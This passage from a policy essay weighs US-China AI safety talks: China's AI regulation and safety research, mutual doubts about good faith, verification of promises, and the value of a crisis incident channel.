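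Events since September mostly support McGuire's diagnosis. Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen, which the September terms on AI had left out, but they put nothing in writing. The dialogue's November round apparently did not take place.

His remedy has less support. Moscow accepted its more demanding agreements with Washington after it had largely caught up, which is the opposite of what he expects from Beijing. His article also omits the possibility that China could respond to tighter controls by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further curbs to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, which would reduce American leverage over time.

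### What China regulates and funds

China's domestic rules contain a good deal about AI safety, which suggests that Beijing's interest in it is more than diplomatic, although the government wrote many of those rules for other reasons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, China began regulating generative AI in 2023 and has since added rules for chatbots that imitate people and for the AI agent OpenClaw.

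China's older rules mostly concern the content of a model's output. A national standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. A model could pass this test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Newer work deals more with what models can do. According to The Korea Times, the safety research group Concordia AI describes this shift in its annual report and links it to the spread of AI agents. Concordia also found that Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. That is good evidence of growing interest, but a count of papers does not show how much of the research the government funded or whether any laboratory used the results.

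Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in Delo that Beijing has sent officials from its internet regulator and planning commission into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. This is the most telling evidence that Beijing takes AI risk seriously. Chinese companies would lose customers abroad under such a limit, so a government interested only in appearances would be unlikely to impose one. But Beijing has not announced any limit, and it might also want one to keep its best models away from foreign competitors.

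Chinese companies' conduct is less reassuring. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models.

The two governments' spending is hard to compare because the China AI Safety and Development Association's budget is not public. Overall, there is fairly strong evidence that Beijing takes dangerous AI capabilities more seriously than it did in 2024, but much less evidence that it would hold back a leading Chinese developer because of them.

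### Doubts about good faith

American sceptics start from China's record of keeping agreements. McGuire calls its compliance with past arms-control commitments poor, and CNAS (2026), which supports talks, makes the same complaint about the 2015 cyber accord. In September, Harding saw growing evidence that Beijing was not keeping even the trade promises it had made in May. Chinese soybean purchases had only just picked up, and the Boeing order was reportedly falling apart. He wants Washington to judge stability by whether China stops coercing others, and to give no credit for meetings alone.

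Chinese sceptics have just as many reasons for doubt. After Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to Brookings. American officials can reply that access would also have helped Chinese hackers. But Chinese banks and hospitals had the same flaws to fix, and Beijing could reasonably question whether Washington saw the danger as shared.

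The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity. They object to Washington's share of the revenue from H200 sales and to the requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese buyers worry about tampering. They also note that on 15 May Trump said chip controls had not come up in Beijing, then said they had.

Xi complained in July about "overstretching the national security concept". The Korea Times column suggests this is because Washington has already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and Chinese officials fear it will use AI safety the same way.

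Beijing also has reason to doubt that American promises will last, because Trump abandoned Biden's AI dialogue. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump's ability to deliver on his promises has declined since the midterm elections. In April 2025 China's Foreign Ministry released a video called "Never Kneel Down". Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China* takes the video as a sign that Beijing sees the Trump administration as a long-term problem to manage and does not expect negotiation to solve it.

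Most of these grievances concern trade and technology, where each government can gain at the other's expense. They are good reasons to expect hard bargaining over anything that affects who leads in AI, but weaker evidence of how either side would treat a warning of an accident that threatened both.

### Changes in conduct

Since 2023, the AI talks have not led to any publicly known change in what laboratories, ministries or armies do. The nuclear pledge did not change any weapon or war plan, and the incident channel is not known to have opened. Chinese safety testing did grow after the Geneva meeting, but Singer argues that this growth made new talks possible, not that it resulted from the old ones. Trump's order on testing American models followed the alarm over Mythos and came months before the New York session.

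The talks have barely been tested, though. In three years the two governments have publicly confirmed only two official sessions on AI, and the second was partly about trade.

Diplomacy has changed behavior in other fields. The 2015 cyber accord probably helped keep Chinese commercial hacking down for a year or two. Guo credits contact between the two governments with the extension of the tariff truce. In both cases, however, each side risked a penalty, such as sanctions or higher tariffs, if the talks failed. Neither side faces a comparable penalty if the AI talks fail.

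Kyle Chan of Brookings describes a smaller effect of talks that does not depend on penalties. Chinese officials wait for approval from the top before they engage with foreigners on a sensitive subject, and an official dialogue gives them that approval. Unofficial meetings cannot replace an official dialogue, however good the scientists who attend.

### What the talks cost the side that leads

The talks give China more time only if they lead the United States to do something more slowly, yet Washington tightened its chip rules days before the November round was due. Washington has made concessions in the wider effort to keep relations calm, such as reportedly leaving some Chinese companies off its main trade blacklist. But the trade truce gives it enough reason to do that, with or without an AI dialogue. The truce and the dialogue are hard to separate completely while the same officials run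 both.

American officials could also give away knowledge during the talks. A careless briefing on how to get a model to give dangerous answers would help Chinese developers as well as regulators. But Chinese developers already study American research papers and train on the outputs of American models, and they learn far more that way than they could from a day of talks.

Former US officials told Chow that AI safety talks also give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China learns from the talks too. Washington probably has more to learn about intentions and Beijing about technology, because American disputes over AI take place largely in public while China's leaders debate in private. CNAS argues that a channel can strengthen deterrence by letting Washington tell Beijing how it would respond to specific behaviour, and rejects the idea that diplomacy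 means accommodation.

By a rough calculation, the incident channel would repay its direct costs even if it lowered the risk of war only slightly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an AI accident between the two countries that looks like an attack, and that the channel would cut the chance of such an accident leading to war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The channel would then lower the yearly risk of war by 0.1 percentage points. If the war cost the world $10 trillion, about what Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 for a war over Taiwan, the channel would be worth $10 billion a year. Even if it were only a tenth as effective, it would be worth $1 billion a year, far more than the salaries of its staff.

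Nobody knows the real percentages, and a channel that officials trusted too much could even raise the risk. The calculation also leaves out anything Washington gave up to get the channel. If Chinese AI may soon be the greatest threat to American security, as McGuire believes, the harm from looser chip controls could easily outweigh the channel's benefits.

### Promises that nobody can check

McGuire considers any agreement to limit China's AI impossible to verify, and Harding doubts that guardrails without verification or enforcement would restrain Beijing. Nobody has yet shown that they are wrong about limits on development. Beijing has the same problem verifying limits on American laboratories, whose best models it cannot access.

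MacCarthy and Schonander answer that some promises do not depend on checking. They argue that in 2024 each government already had its own reasons to keep nuclear decisions under human control, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This account somewhat understates the difficulty of reaching agreement, since China had refused broader wording two months earlier. Their argument also implies that such promises have limited effect, because each government promises only what it already wants to do.

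An unverified promise can still be useful, because breaking it can serve as a warning. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that such promises create shared expectations, and that a government that departs from them may reveal its intentions early. For example, European states, Russia, the United States and Canada agreed to share information about their military forces under the Vienna Document. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked it to ask Russia to explain the troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia's failure to answer was a warning sign, but it did not prevent the invasion, and in 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information.

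This works only when outsiders can see that a promise has been broken. Ukraine could see the troops, but Washington and Beijing could not see a laboratory quietly letting its AI do forbidden research. A promise to acknowledge every message on the incident channel would meet that condition, because the sender would know at once if no reply came.

### In calm times and in a crisis

In ordinary times, the benefits of a channel are small but fairly dependable. Officials learn whom to call and can correct mistaken ideas about each other's plans. Even McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence between them. These benefits fade if the two sides skip meetings, as they apparently did in November. War on the Rocks warns that regular meetings can also become an end in themselves, with officials counting sessions without addressing practical problems.

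A channel could be worth far more in a crisis, but it is much less certain to work. The hotline to Moscow helped prevent miscalculation in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, but China has a poor record of answering American calls in a crisis.

Nearly all the value in the calculation above comes from rare crises, when the channel is least reliable. Washington's war plans should therefore not depend on a Chinese reply, and Beijing, which has its own doubts about American candour, should be equally careful. Meetings in calm times would do the most good if they settled who may answer a message at night without asking a superior.
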